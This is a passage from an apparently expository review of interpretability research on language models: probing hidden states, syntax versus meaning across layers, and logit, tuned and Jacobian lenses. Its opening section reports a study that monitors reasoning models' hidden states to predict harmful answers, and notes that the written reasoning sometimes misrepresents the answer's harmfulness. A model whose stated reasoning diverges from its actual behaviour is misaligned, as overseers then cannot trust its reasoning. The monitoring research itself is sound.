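A probe applied at every generated token gives a similar curve over time for a single property. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) did this with seven reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used the hidden states of the prompt and the written reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. The reasoning text itself is not always a reliable guide, because its harmfulness did not match the answer's in 3 to 12 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

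Readings from single tokens were unstable. On a scale from 0 to 1, they changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. The researchers obtained much steadier curves with a running average, and with a running maximum in each dimension of the probe's internal vector $z$:

$$\bar{z}_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i.$$

Much of that steadiness comes from combining the probe's outputs across tokens. One more token hardly changes an average over a thousand, and a running maximum can't fall even when the probe's output does. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that the model's state changes smoothly.

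Across all models and types of training data, AUROC averaged 72.0 percent for the last token, 91.3 for average pooling and 92.5 for max pooling. This seems to conflict with the studies of prompts in which the last token did as well as an average or better. Part of the difference comes from the training data. For probes trained on texts in a template with a question about whether they were harmful, the last token averaged 70.5 and max pooling 92.1. For probes trained on the models' own reasoning, the figures were 85.5 and 96.0. Matching the training data to the test data thus roughly halved the gap, to about ten points.

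The curves also changed where the prompt ended and the reasoning began. When the model was going to give a safe answer, the predicted probability of harm dropped there. Predictions of harm kept improving as the probe covered more of the reasoning. But on mathematics problems, wrong final answers could be predicted nearly as well after the first 5 percent of the reasoning as at the end. Chrabąszcz and colleagues interpret this as instability that appears almost immediately. But their classifier also used readings from the prompt, so it may partly have detected which problems were hard before the model made any error.

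### A better representation or new content

Wang and colleagues suggest that generating text makes the caption's meaning easier to recover from the hidden states, since the prompt already contains the caption. But the model also adds information. For example, Qwen3-14B added Dublin and a date to the caption "Poolbeg generating station after being closed down", using what it had learned in training. Vectors for such a text could align better with the pictures because the text contains more information about the subject, even if the model's representation of the caption itself has not improved.

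Several results suggest that added content affects alignment. OLMo3 placed the power station near Toronto. When Qwen3 read OLMo3's texts, averaging over more tokens first raised alignment and then lowered it. OLMo3's hidden states aligned better with the pictures when it read Qwen3's texts than when it read its own. Word order accounted for only part of the alignment, which fell but stayed above chance when the researchers shuffled the generated tokens and had the model reread them.

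In their earlier paper, *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested the role of content by instructing Qwen3-32B to imagine either seeing or hearing what a caption described. The instruction to see made the model's generated tokens align better with an image model and worse with a sound model, and the instruction to hear did the opposite. Neither instruction improved alignment when the researchers used only prompt tokens.

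One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, a Thai dish of fried rice in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat it, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When cued to see, the model wrote about toppings such as shrimp and chicken, which the caption doesn't mention, and the nearest neighbours were other dishes.

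The details have to suit the scene, since adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered alignment. Rewriting the generated texts without sensory words also lowered it. Longer texts helped up to 256 tokens, but alignment could fall again at 512 as the model drifted off the subject. The model could also drift early, as it did with a caption for a map of Suess, a place on Mars. Given the cue to see, it wrote about Dr. Seuss and Narnia, and the caption's neighbours no longer had a clear connection to maps of Mars.

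The jump at "Let me recall what I know" is the best evidence that the representation improved, because it came before the text contained any new facts. But the hidden state may already have contained facts that the model was about to write. To test this, the model could paraphrase the caption for 128 tokens without adding anything. If the average still scored about 0.41, better representation would account for the gain, while a score near 0.18 would point to new content.

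An older method uses generated text without counting its content as part of the sentence's meaning. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, define the meaning of a sentence, for a given model, as how likely it makes every possible continuation. To compare sentences $u$ and $v$, they have the model write 20 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long, and calculate

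$$d(u,v) \approx \frac{1}{40} \sum_{c} \left| \frac{1}{m_c} \sum_{i=1}^{m_c} \log \frac{P(a_i \mid u, a_{<i})}{P(a_i \mid v, a_{<i})} \right|.$$

The outer sum runs over all 40 continuations $c$, and $a_1, \dots, a_{m_c}$ are the tokens of one continuation. "Anyone who breaks them will be fined" is a plausible continuation of both "We must carefully observe the rules" and its paraphrase, so it adds little to the distance between them. It is an unlikely continuation of "We can barely see the stars", so it adds much more to the distance between that sentence and the first. Facts in a continuation affect the distance only if they are more likely after one sentence than after the other.

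With Falcon-7B, this method reached an average correlation of 65.7 (out of 100) with human ratings of sentence similarity. Comparing next-token probabilities instead gave correlations of 22.4 at the last token and 24.5 when averaged over the sentence. Liu and colleagues thus showed that continuations reflect a sentence's meaning much better than the next token alone. Their method uses output probabilities rather than hidden states, so it cannot produce a score for each layer.

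### Why averaging prompt tokens helped in one study and not in another

In DeepSeek-V3, averaging the representations of a sentence's tokens matched translations better than using the last token's representation, but averaging over prompt tokens gave no such benefit in Qwen3-14B. The two studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the result.

| | Acevedo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
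|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-14B |
| Input | Plain sentences from novels, 40 to 80 tokens | Captions after an instruction to imagine the scene |
| Compared with | Translations, read by the same model | Pictures, processed by DINOv2 |
| Tokens | Last 20, without final punctuation | Prompt tokens, including the instruction |
| Layer | All layers; best in the centre | Last layer |
| Main score | Information Imbalance | Debiased CKA |

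The instruction is probably a large part of the explanation. It comes before the caption, so under the causal mask, its hidden states are identical in all 1,024 prompts. If the vectors at these $m$ tokens add up to $C$ and those at the $n$ caption tokens add up to $S$, the average over both is

$$\frac{C + S}{m + n}.$$

$C$ contains nothing about the caption, but it influences the average more when the caption is short. Two captions can therefore have similar averages because they are the same length. Wang and colleagues scale every average to norm 1, but this does not fix the problem because $C$ also changes the vector's direction.

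The instruction also makes the end of the prompt more useful. There, the model has to prepare a description of the scene, whereas the last token in the DeepSeek-V3 study came just before punctuation. The last token was therefore a stronger alternative to averaging in Qwen3-14B than in DeepSeek-V3.

How the average compares with the last token also depends on the score. In the table of retrieval results for Qwen3-14B, the average over caption tokens beat the last caption token on both neighbour-based tests, with 7.8 against 6.2 percent of shared neighbours and a median rank of 12 against 19. Cluster agreement was slightly lower for the average. Averaging therefore helped on neighbour-based scores in both studies. But the choice of score can't fully explain the results, because Acevedo and colleagues found that the average also beat the last token on CKA in DeepSeek-V3's last layer.

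We don't know how much of the disagreement each difference explains. An experiment could separate the effects of the instruction, the layer and the similarity measure by running Qwen3-14B on the same captions with and without the instruction, and scoring the central and last layers with both CKA and Information Imbalance. Repeating this with translations instead of pictures would show whether averaging helps most when the other text contains roughly the same list of words.

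### Prompt tokens peak in the middle, generated tokens late

The best layer also depends on the kind of token. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, prompt tokens aligned best with the pictures at intermediate layers, as in many earlier studies, while generated tokens aligned best at late layers. This late peak appeared in several models. Because generated tokens peak late, the comparison of 0.410 with 0.184 at the last layer favours them. The gap is probably smaller when each kind of token is measured at its best layer.

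Averaging over both layers and tokens did about as well as using the best single layer. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues often got a higher score from the average over all layers than from any single layer, but there they measured neighbourhood overlap instead of debiased CKA.

Wang and colleagues leave the reversal an open question. It may depend on what the model has to predict. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that roughly the last 15 percent of layers refine hidden states for next-token prediction, which would explain why tasks that use hidden states as embeddings work best at intermediate layers. At a prompt token, the next word may have little to do with the picture as a whole. In a description, the next words name what is in the scene, so a late hidden state that predicts them also represents part of the scene. One test would be to have the model read the caption and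 then count upwards from one. If this explanation is right, late layers should align poorly with the pictures during the counting, and intermediate layers should lose less alignment.

The number of tokens could also matter. If late layers contain more token-specific information, averaging over 128 tokens would remove much more of it than averaging over a short caption. One could test this by averaging only as many generated tokens as the caption has. If the peak then moved to the middle, the number of tokens would be a large part of the explanation. A result from DeepSeek-V3 fits this account. Acevedo and colleagues joined five captions for each picture into one longer text and compared its averaged prompt tokens with DINOv2. Agreement levelled off at a relative depth of about 0.6 and stayed stable to the end. However, they used a different model and score, so the length of the text may not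 be the reason.

The image vectors might bias the results towards late layers, because DINOv2 represents visual details that a description supplies. Replacing the pictures with translations of the captions would show whether generated tokens still peak in late layers when the reference contains only what the caption states.

The first token's massive activations are a less likely cause, because they should lower the prompt's score in the middle layers, where it peaked. Leaving out the first token might make that peak higher.

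Finally, the researchers compared short human-written texts with longer model-written ones, so length and authorship varied together. Giving Qwen3-14B a 128-token human-written description after the same prompt would separate the two factors. If the hidden states for that description also aligned best at late layers, the reversal would not require the model to have written the text.

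## Telling meaning apart from sentence structure

A sentence and its translation often share grammar as well as meaning. "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas" and "We must carefully observe the rules" both have a modal verb near the start and the object at the end. A layer that represented only the sequence of word types could therefore score well on translations. To find out which layers represent meaning, a researcher needs sentence pairs that share only grammar, pairs that share only meaning, and a way to remove either grammar or meaning from a vector.

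### The 2019 claim about BERT

Older language software was often a pipeline that labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, and then identified who did what to whom. Two 2019 papers reported a similar order in BERT's layers. In one of them, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes for eight tasks and measured how much each probe improved when given one more layer. They then averaged the layer numbers for each task, weighted by these gains. Parts of speech had the lowest average, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across nearly all of them.

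In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (2019), Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah ran ten probing tasks on the 12 layers of a smaller BERT. They concluded that the bottom layers capture surface features such as sentence length, the middle layers capture syntax and the top layers capture meaning. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) calls this conclusion surprising, because only one semantic task peaked at the last layer.

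*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested both claims statistically. In Jawahar and colleagues' table, the three syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9. Four of the five semantic tasks peak at the same layers, and the fifth at layer 12. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and its place in the pipeline was 0.596, but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. Niu and colleagues also argued that the most semantic tasks in the other paper were too spread out across layers for an average layer number to mean much. In their own experiments, the token that a probe relied on was more stable than the layer. For example, probes for whether a subject was singular or plural relied on the subject noun at almost every layer.

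Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers, 56 of which used probes to locate syntax. These most often found it strongest in the middle layers, though usually not only there. Probes also don't show where a model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy most in the upper layers, by as much as 41 percentage points.

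### Syntax twins and centroids

Acevedo and colleagues studied syntax and meaning in the same sentences, without training a probe for their main results. They started with 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words, built on 96 part-of-speech templates. For each sentence, a language model wrote a "syntax twin", a sentence with the same template and an unrelated meaning. For example, "We can barely see the stars" is a twin of "We must carefully observe the rules". On average, twins shared about a tenth of their words.

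ChatGPT also paraphrased each sentence using a different structure, and the researchers discarded pairs that shared too many words. Language models then translated the sentences into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and speakers of each language checked samples. The instructions for the original sentences ruled out proper nouns, which keeps shared names from making a sentence and its translation look alike.

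The researchers averaged the vectors of sentences with the same template to get a syntactic centroid, $S$. The meanings of these sentences differ, so they should largely cancel out, leaving what the template contributes. The semantic centroid, $T$, is the average over a sentence's six translations. It includes neither the English original nor its paraphrase. To remove a centroid from a sentence vector $X$, they subtracted the part of $X$ that lies along it:

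$$X \perp S = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{\lVert S \rVert^2}\, S$$

If $X$ is (3, 4) and $S$ is (2, 0), the result is (0, 4). Amnesic probing also uses this formula but removes the same direction from every vector, whereas here the direction depends on the sentence's template or meaning.

Subtracting the whole centroid would be simpler, but it can create similarity. If neither a sentence nor its paraphrase has any component along $T$, subtracting $T$ from both gives each a component of $-T$, which makes them more alike. Acevedo and colleagues saw this when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation instead of the projection along it.

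Removing any direction might disturb a vector enough to lower its similarity to others. To control for this, the researchers removed the centroid of a randomly chosen template or of an unrelated sentence. They also shuffled the pairs, which brought the similarity score to about 0 at every layer.

### Two layer profiles

In DeepSeek-V3, syntactic twins had high similarity at every layer, above 0.7 with concatenated tokens and above 0.4 with averaged tokens. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. Translations into each of the six languages showed a similar pattern.

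This only partly agrees with the 2019 pipeline. Meaning does become prominent later than syntax, but syntax doesn't fade at that point, and meaning peaks in the middle layers rather than the top ones. The depth of this peak varies between models. Qwen2-7b resembled DeepSeek-V3, but in Gemma3-12b the semantic peak came much earlier, and similarity then dropped to its lowest point in the network.

The model doesn't need to analyse grammar to produce the high score for twins in the first layers. Concatenation compares sentences position by position, and a token's embedding may already indicate whether it is a noun or a verb. The score also depends on whether neighbouring sentences have neighbouring twins. With about 22 sentences per template, a layer can score well just by grouping sentences with the same sequence of word types.

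Shared words could explain the paraphrase scores. The low similarity in early layers counts against this, but not decisively, because the researchers pooled only the last three tokens of each sentence. In the first layers, the representations of those tokens contain little information about the rest of the sentence. In deeper layers, attention could have added information about words that the two sentences share elsewhere, such as "rules" in the example.

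The pooling rule affected the two kinds of similarity in opposite ways. Averaging, which discards much of the word order, lowered the similarity of twins and raised that of paraphrases. The researchers found the same contrast when they measured how much of a sentence vector lies along each centroid, using the squared cosine:

$$\frac{(X \cdot S)^2}{\lVert X \rVert^2\, \lVert S \rVert^2}$$

Concatenating tokens gave a larger syntactic share, while averaging them gave a larger semantic share. A study that only averages tokens will therefore tend to find more meaning and less syntax than one that concatenates them, even at the same layer of the same model. The researchers averaged tokens in most experiments of their earlier translation study, which probably made the central peak more pronounced. The peak doesn't depend on averaging, since paraphrases also had one with concatenated tokens.

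Removing a sentence's own syntactic centroid greatly reduced the similarity of twins, and removing its semantic centroid did the same for paraphrases, mainly in the central layers. The effect is large for a single direction in a space of 7,168 dimensions, or 43,008 for six concatenated tokens. This suggests the model represents part of both syntax and meaning linearly, as components added to the rest of the vector.

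Random centroids generally had a smaller effect, which suggests that the removal is specific to the template or the meaning. The exception was syntax with concatenated tokens, where a random template's centroid also had a strong effect in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues leave this unexplained. A component common to all the vectors could be responsible. Suppose a sentence vector is $m + x$ and an unrelated centroid is $m + s$, where $m$ has length 3, $x$ and $s$ have length 1, and all three are at right angles. Removing the centroid from the sentence leaves

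$$0.1\,m + x - 0.9\,s.$$

The operation has mostly removed the common vector and added a reversed copy of another template's contribution. Subtracting the average of all the vectors beforehand would prevent this.

### Removing one and testing the other

If syntax and meaning were fully separate, removing one would leave the other intact. Removing the semantic centroid had little effect on the similarity of twins, about the same as removing a random semantic centroid. But removing the syntactic centroid reduced the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers. This reduction was larger than the one from removing a random template's centroid, but much smaller than the one from removing the sentence's own semantic centroid.

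Acevedo and colleagues also tested how removal affects two other tasks. In the first, a linear classifier identified a sentence's template. In the second, they checked whether a sentence's own paraphrase was among the three paraphrases with the highest cosine similarity to it. The table gives the best result at any layer of DeepSeek-V3.

| Removed from the sentence vector | Template accuracy | Paraphrase recall |
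|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its own semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| A random semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Its own syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A random syntactic centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Removing meaning left template accuracy unchanged, and removing syntax slightly improved paraphrase recall. The other two models gave similar results, with recall rising from 0.55 to 0.64 in Gemma3-12b but only from 0.91 to 0.92 in Qwen2-7b. These figures come from single runs, and the best layer may differ from row to row, so they provide no evidence about depth.

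The fall in template accuracy to 0.10 may overstate how much syntax the removal eliminated. The researchers trained the classifier on the twins' complete vectors but tested it on the original sentences' vectors with their centroids removed. A new classifier, trained on vectors without centroids, might still identify the template. A good deal of meaning also survived removing the semantic centroid, since two-thirds of sentences still had their paraphrase among the top three.

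The rise in recall seems to conflict with the similarity results, in which removing syntax made paraphrases less alike. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the syntactic centroid includes information relevant to meaning, such as the position of nouns relative to the verb. This could explain the drop in similarity but not the rise in recall.

The two tests compare different things, which may resolve the conflict. Recall compares a sentence directly with its own paraphrase. The two are designed to differ in structure, so the syntactic part of the vector mostly drives them apart, and removing it improves recall. The similarity score measures whether neighbouring sentences have neighbouring paraphrases. ChatGPT may have rephrased sentences with the same template in similar ways. For example, it might have turned "We should fairly distribute the tasks" into "The tasks should be distributed with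 fairness", and "We must carefully follow the rules" into "The rules must be followed with care". The two originals would be neighbours because of their grammar, and so would the two paraphrases. Removing syntax would then lower the score even if no meaning were lost.

A researcher could test this explanation by counting only neighbours with different templates. If removing the syntactic centroid still lowered the score, the way ChatGPT rephrased each template could not fully explain the drop.

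The drop may also depend on which features are classed as syntax and which as meaning. The part-of-speech tags distinguish past from present tense and singular from plural nouns. A paraphrase usually keeps both tense and number, so removing the syntactic centroid may remove information that the two sentences share. Jawahar and colleagues counted tense and number as semantic. Some of the disagreement over which layers represent meaning could come from classifying features differently.

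Other researchers have looked for separate syntactic and semantic directions without using centroids. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, suggested that BERT has one subspace for syntax and another for semantics. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained a matrix to divide the hidden states of small language models into a syntactic part, a semantic part and a remainder. They tested whether the semantic part was better than the syntactic part at finding paraphrases, and whether the syntactic part was better at finding sentences with the same template.

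The selectivity score is 0 when both parts do equally well and 1 when only the intended part succeeds. When the matrix could only sort the individual numbers of a vector into groups, selectivity was 0.33 for syntax and 0.16 for meaning. When it could also rotate the space, the scores rose to 0.85 and 0.67. Syntax and meaning therefore seem to occupy different directions, although the same numbers contribute to both.

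Saha and colleagues found high selectivity at every layer, without the late start that paraphrases show in DeepSeek-V3. The measures differ enough to explain this. A trained matrix can extract a small semantic component that has little influence on distances between whole vectors. Selectivity is also a ratio, so it can stay high at a layer where few paraphrases can be matched even with the semantic component. Their paraphrases also often shared many words, which could make them easy to match in early layers.

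### What the templates and centroids leave out

A part-of-speech sequence, or template, only roughly represents a sentence's grammar. Acevedo and colleagues point out that two sentences can share a template and still differ in structure. In "She ate the soup with a spoon", for example, the last three words describe the eating, while in "She bought the house with a garden" they describe the house. They checked examples of every template and found that most sentences with the same template shared a structure. The templates can therefore distinguish many structures, but the experiment can't show whether a layer distinguishes two structures with the same template.

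The sentences were also short, with ten words at most. The researchers used the last six tokens for syntax and the last three for meaning, though using six for meaning gave nearly the same results. But three or six tokens cover a much smaller share of a forty-word sentence than of a ten-word one. Longer sentences can also contain nested clauses, which these templates never include.

In the central layers, the two centroids together accounted for at most about 40 percent of a sentence vector's squared length. The rest may include syntax and meaning that an average doesn't capture, as well as information about particular words or the next token. The share doesn't measure how much information the centroids carry, since a short component can matter more to an answer than a long one.

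In Pythia-6.9b, a model whose developers released copies from different stages of training, the syntactic centroid alone accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early in training, while the semantic share built up gradually later. This difference in timing supports treating the two as different components, although Pythia's developers did not design it for the languages used to build the semantic centroids.

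Acevedo and colleagues did not test whether removing a centroid changes the model's output. A model can encode grammatical information without that information affecting what it writes. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), Lu, Wang and Huang examined pairs of sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence, such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is the one who would leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John is. For sentences of the second kind, a probe on Qwen3-14B identified the right person every time, but the model preferred the correct paraphrase only 58 percent of the time. The true gap may be smaller, because the test had 24 such sentences across three languages and the probe's score is the best over all layers and several combinations of tokens.

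## Reading a single token at each layer

Following a single token through the layers can show how the model combines the pieces of one word, when it resolves the meaning of an ambiguous word, and when it forms its prediction of the next word. Similarity scores and centroids can't show these changes because they describe what many sentences have in common. The changes happen at particular positions, and a sentence vector blends those positions with the rest of the sentence. To follow a single token, the researcher needs a way to turn one hidden state into something readable.

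### From word pieces to words

Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Because of the causal mask, only the last piece can draw on all the others, so researchers look for a representation of the complete word there.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they found the input embedding closest to the last piece's hidden state. If it was the embedding of "cats", the model had in effect recovered the word. The success rate began to climb after layer 4 and peaked at more than 80 percent around layer 15 of 32. It then fell, possibly because the hidden state was turning into a prediction of the next word.

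Words that always take several tokens have no embedding to compare with. For these, the researchers inserted the last token's hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 wrote out the original word in 64 percent of cases. For 23 percent of the words, it failed to do so with a vector from any layer.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the mechanism in the same model. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the split word's last piece and the hidden state for the unsplit word, near the end of the network. Some splits work much better than others. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", but after "advance" and "d" it predicts "raft", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word.

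To separate the effects of a layer's attention and feed-forward steps, Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones. Some pairs share their last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", so only attention can bring the difference to the last position. Copying the second layer's attention output from the successful run into the failed one closed 53 percent of the gap to the successful word's vector. Other pairs share their first piece, such as the splits of "folder" and "food" that begin with "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed 1 percent of the gap, and copying the feed-forward output closed 53 percent. Attention evidently carries a signal from the earlier piece to the last position, where the feed-forward step combines it with the last piece.

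After three layers, the last piece of a two-piece word held enough information to close 80 percent of the gap. Six-piece words took about four more layers. Across twelve models, the process took up the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers, and it was fastest in models whose attention uses the relative distance between tokens.

Llama 2 7B thus seems to recover a word after about three layers, at layers 5 to 7, or at layer 15, depending on the test. These results are compatible because the tests have different requirements. Copying a hidden state and letting the later layers finish shows when the state contains the necessary information. Inserting the state into a prompt works only if the model can use it as input, and matching it to an embedding works only if the two are similar. The tests also used different words.

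In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. At the last token of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens as it forms a representation of the whole word or name. However, the probes were trained on random text, so they could also fail if this information survives in a different form at the ends of words.

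A sentence vector that averages over the tokens of "northeastern" therefore probably mixes one vector for a word with three for fragments. These averages will include more fragments in languages whose words the tokeniser splits more often.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens turns a hidden state into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The oldest, the logit lens, comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer known as nostalgebraist. It treats the hidden state after layer $\ell$ as though it were the last one:

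$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

To apply the logit lens, the researcher normalises the vector, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and sorts the tokens by score. This assumes that a direction stands for the same token at every layer. The assumption is plausible in late layers, where few additions to the residual stream remain, but less so in early ones. Suppose a model stores "rules" along the direction (1, 0) at layer 10, later layers move it to (0, 1), and the unembedding row for "rules" is (0, 1). The logit lens then gives "rules" a score of 0 at layer 10, even though the model has stored it there.

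The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a correction for each layer. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this kind of lens as

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = (I + A_\ell)\,h_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad \text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\tilde{h}_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ until the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. In the example, training would make $I + A_{10}$ turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). The lens allows coordinates to change with depth, but it relies on one map per layer to undo the change in every text.

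The correction makes a large difference in early layers. In two models with 32 billion parameters, Lombardo and colleagues' lens ranked the model's eventual prediction first at about 20 percent of positions from layer 1 onwards, while the logit lens almost never did so until late in the network. This doesn't show that the model had already computed its prediction at layer 1, because some words almost determine the next one, and a trained map can learn such pairs even if the hidden state contains little more than the current token.

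### The Jacobian lens

A trained lens can report the answer too early because it learns to use anything that correlates with the final prediction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, relies on cause and effect instead. It identifies which words a small change to a hidden state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) presented the J-lens, and one of the paper's experiments replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

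If the hidden state at position $t$ changes slightly, the final hidden states at $t$ and at all later positions $t'$ change too. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues average it over prompts $p$, source positions $t$ and target positions $t'$. With $L$ for the last layer and $N$ for the number of matrices averaged, this gives

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

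Averaging over prompts separates a concept from its use in any one prompt. When the question is about legs, a small push towards "spider" also makes "eight" more likely, but in most texts it doesn't. Suppose the push raises the score of "eight" by 1 in only 2 of 100 prompts, and the score of "spider" by 1 in 30 of them. The average increases are 0.02 and 0.30, so the lens reads the direction as "spider".

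Averaging over source positions $t$ gives one matrix that applies anywhere in a text. Averaging over target positions $t'$ includes effects on later words, since a model may form a concept long before it has a chance to mention it. A version restricted to $t' = t$ would count only effects on the next word and so be closer to the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, though ten texts were enough for their lens to outperform the other two at finding intermediate concepts. They report similar results from versions that count only effects on the current token or only effects on later ones. But an outside reviewer whom Anthropic invited to comment publicly looked at the same comparisons and credited most of the advantage over the logit lens to the later tokens.

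| Lens | Vector passed to the unembedding | Source of the map | Assumption about coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $h_\ell$ | None | The same at every layer |
| Tuned lens | $(I + A_\ell)h_\ell + b_\ell$ | Training on the model's final predictions | One learned map per layer converts them |
| Jacobian lens | $J_\ell h_\ell$ | Average of derivatives | One linear map per layer gives the typical effect of a small change |

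The researchers compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered this concept most often in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. One question required the model to identify Mars in order to answer "red". On this question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from a relative depth of 0.38 onwards.

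In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage in prediction came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input, so its predictions there were largely a constant guess. Lombardo and colleagues' 20 percent is probably too high to come from a constant guess, so trained lenses may behave differently in different models.

### Where the J-lens becomes readable

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise until a relative depth of about 0.38. From there to about 0.92, they are words for concepts related to the text, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token. Several measurements change at about the same two depths. In the middle band, the scores concentrate on a few tokens, and the top token tends to stay the same from one position to the next. In the final layers, the top token again changes with each position, and its agreement with the model's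 actual next token rises steeply.

The band also shows the steps of some calculations in order. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. The values 21, 42 and 49 all rose in the ranking early in the band. The value 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about 8 percent of the network later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

The start of the band could be an artefact. An average derivative has to summarise everything between a layer and the output, so it may simply work badly at a distance. To check, Gurnee and colleagues ran a test that doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. At each layer they measured how far the hidden state had moved from the pure version of country B towards that of country A:

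$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha) - h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1) - h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1) - h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}$$

In early layers, this share rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From a relative depth of about 0.38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold, so by that depth the model represented a single country. This is good evidence that something in the model itself changes at that depth, independently of the lens.

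The result may not apply to natural ambiguity, because a half-and-half embedding never occurs in ordinary text. An ambiguous word such as "observe" has a normal embedding and takes its sense from the words around it. The earlier comparison of ambiguous words in GPT-2 and Qwen models doesn't resolve this, because it measured distances between contexts rather than the point at which the model selects one sense.

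The J-lens also reads only a small part of each vector. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt hidden states from the active J-lens directions, typically about 25, and these accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance. A score such as CKA depends on the whole vector, so the band of layers where readouts make sense may differ from the layers where translations look most alike.

### What a word in a readout stands for

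At "observe" in "We must carefully observe the rules", a lens might show "obey", "the" and "fine" in the same ranked list. "Obey" would describe what the current word means, "the" would be the model's next word, and "fine" would be something the model could mention later if the text turned to penalties.

Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", inside "crookedly", the J-lens showed "fruit" and "thoughts" in intermediate layers and ranked "orange" first over a range of layers. In the final layers it instead showed "edly", the rest of the word. "Orange" is unrelated to the meaning of "crookedly", and the model wasn't about to write it.

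The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, it supplied one, but "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readouts. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. A missing word is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the information, especially for grammar, which a model can apply without naming it.

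This distinction matters for an attempted replication on GPT-2, in which the J-lens failed. The replication measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The logit lens ranked it higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. More fitting data didn't change the outcome. But next-token prediction is also the J-lens's weakest task in Anthropic's own tests, where it trails even the logit lens through most of the network. The replication did not test for unspoken intermediate concepts, the task on which the J-lens did best.

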